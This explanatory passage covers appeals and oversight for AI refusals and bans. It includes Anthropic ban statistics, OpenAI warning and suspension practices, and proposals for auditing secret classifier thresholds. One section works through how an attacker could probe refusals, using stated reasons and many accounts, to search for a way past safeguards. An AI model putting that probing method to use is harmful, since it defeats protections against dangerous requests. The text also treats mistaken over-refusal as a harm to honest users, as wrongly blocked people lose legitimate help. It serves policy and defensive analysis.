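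Formal appeals at AI companies mostly concern accounts. OpenAI gives the reason for a warning, suspension or closure in a private notice, and the user can ask for a review. However, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" give details and reasons. OpenAI may also act against people who misuse the complaints process. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, one user complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation. OpenAI replied that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

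Someone who has been refused once has fewer options. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people to try again with a narrower request, but warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. They can also press a thumbs-down button, or write to support if the system repeatedly blocks something clearly harmless.

Social media users in the EU can take disputes with platforms to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, but no AI assistant.

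Anthropic publishes figures for banned accounts. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
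| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Applying the 11% appeal success rate to all bans would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is almost certainly too many, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The totals also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and exclude refusals.

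For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed. Those decisions include removed posts as well as suspended accounts, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

### Making attempts expensive

Suppose a developer suspends an account for the rest of the week after five refusals on a sensitive subject. In the same five-detail example, an attacker without reasons may need 1,023 failed attempts, which would take almost four years. With element-level reasons, the attacker needs at most 15, which would take three weeks. An honest user who understands the first explanation uses only one refusal. The limit therefore slows probing without withholding explanations, although the search is still feasible with element-level reasons.

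The limit fails if one person can easily open many accounts. With 50 accounts, the search takes about four weeks without reasons but can be finished within the first week with them. This is the best argument for tying fuller explanations to identity checks. Someone who has to show a passport for each account can't easily open 50, so the limit holds and the developer can explain more.

Actual penalties rely more on warnings and suspensions than on openly counting attempts. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off access. An app can send OpenAI a code for each user so that a penalty applies to one person rather than the entire app. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs extra checks, which slows a long search for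 a way around the safeguards.

These penalties can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a user's code. A developer that penalises users for refused requests ought to remove mistaken refusals from their records, which requires an appeals process that covers refusals as well as bans.

### Letting auditors see a secret threshold

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", but it doesn't state the thresholds. An outside auditor could check them in confidence.

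The auditor would need the threshold, the classifier and a random sample of real decisions. Running the sample through the classifier again would show whether the company applied the threshold it claimed. People could then label the sample to find the mistakes. If 300 of 1,000 sampled refusals were false, the true share of false refusals would probably lie between 27% and 33%. The auditor could also try other thresholds. If raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 halved the false refusals and let through hardly any more harmful requests, the company would have to justify 0.80. To check the stated reasons, the auditor could remove from a request the element that the refusal named and see whether the request then passed.

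A company could still change the threshold the day after the audit. To make such a change visible, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a code computed from the threshold that changes whenever the threshold does. The computation would have to include a long random number. Otherwise, anyone could compute the code for every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and look for a match, much as researchers recovered Stable Diffusion's hidden words. The auditor would also have to return periodically to check that the live system used the same threshold as the code.

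Even a careful audit requires the public to trust the auditor, because users can't see how the company chose it, who paid for the audit, or which questions it never asked. A user whose account was suspended still can't check whether their count exceeded the limit. Outsiders also can't argue that the limit is too strict, although setting it is partly a judgement about how many honest people a company may inconvenience to stop one attacker. Meta's Oversight Board was already reviewing individual decisions when it asked the company to publish its list of dangerous organisations, so it apparently didn't consider outside review enough.

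Auditors could publish their methods and the error rates they find while keeping the threshold secret. Outside researchers could do more if they had access to the same records and the right to publish without the company's approval. If auditors or researchers reported that a filter wrongly refuses 30% of medical questions in Estonian, the public would have something specific to object to, and attackers wouldn't learn which harmful requests will pass.
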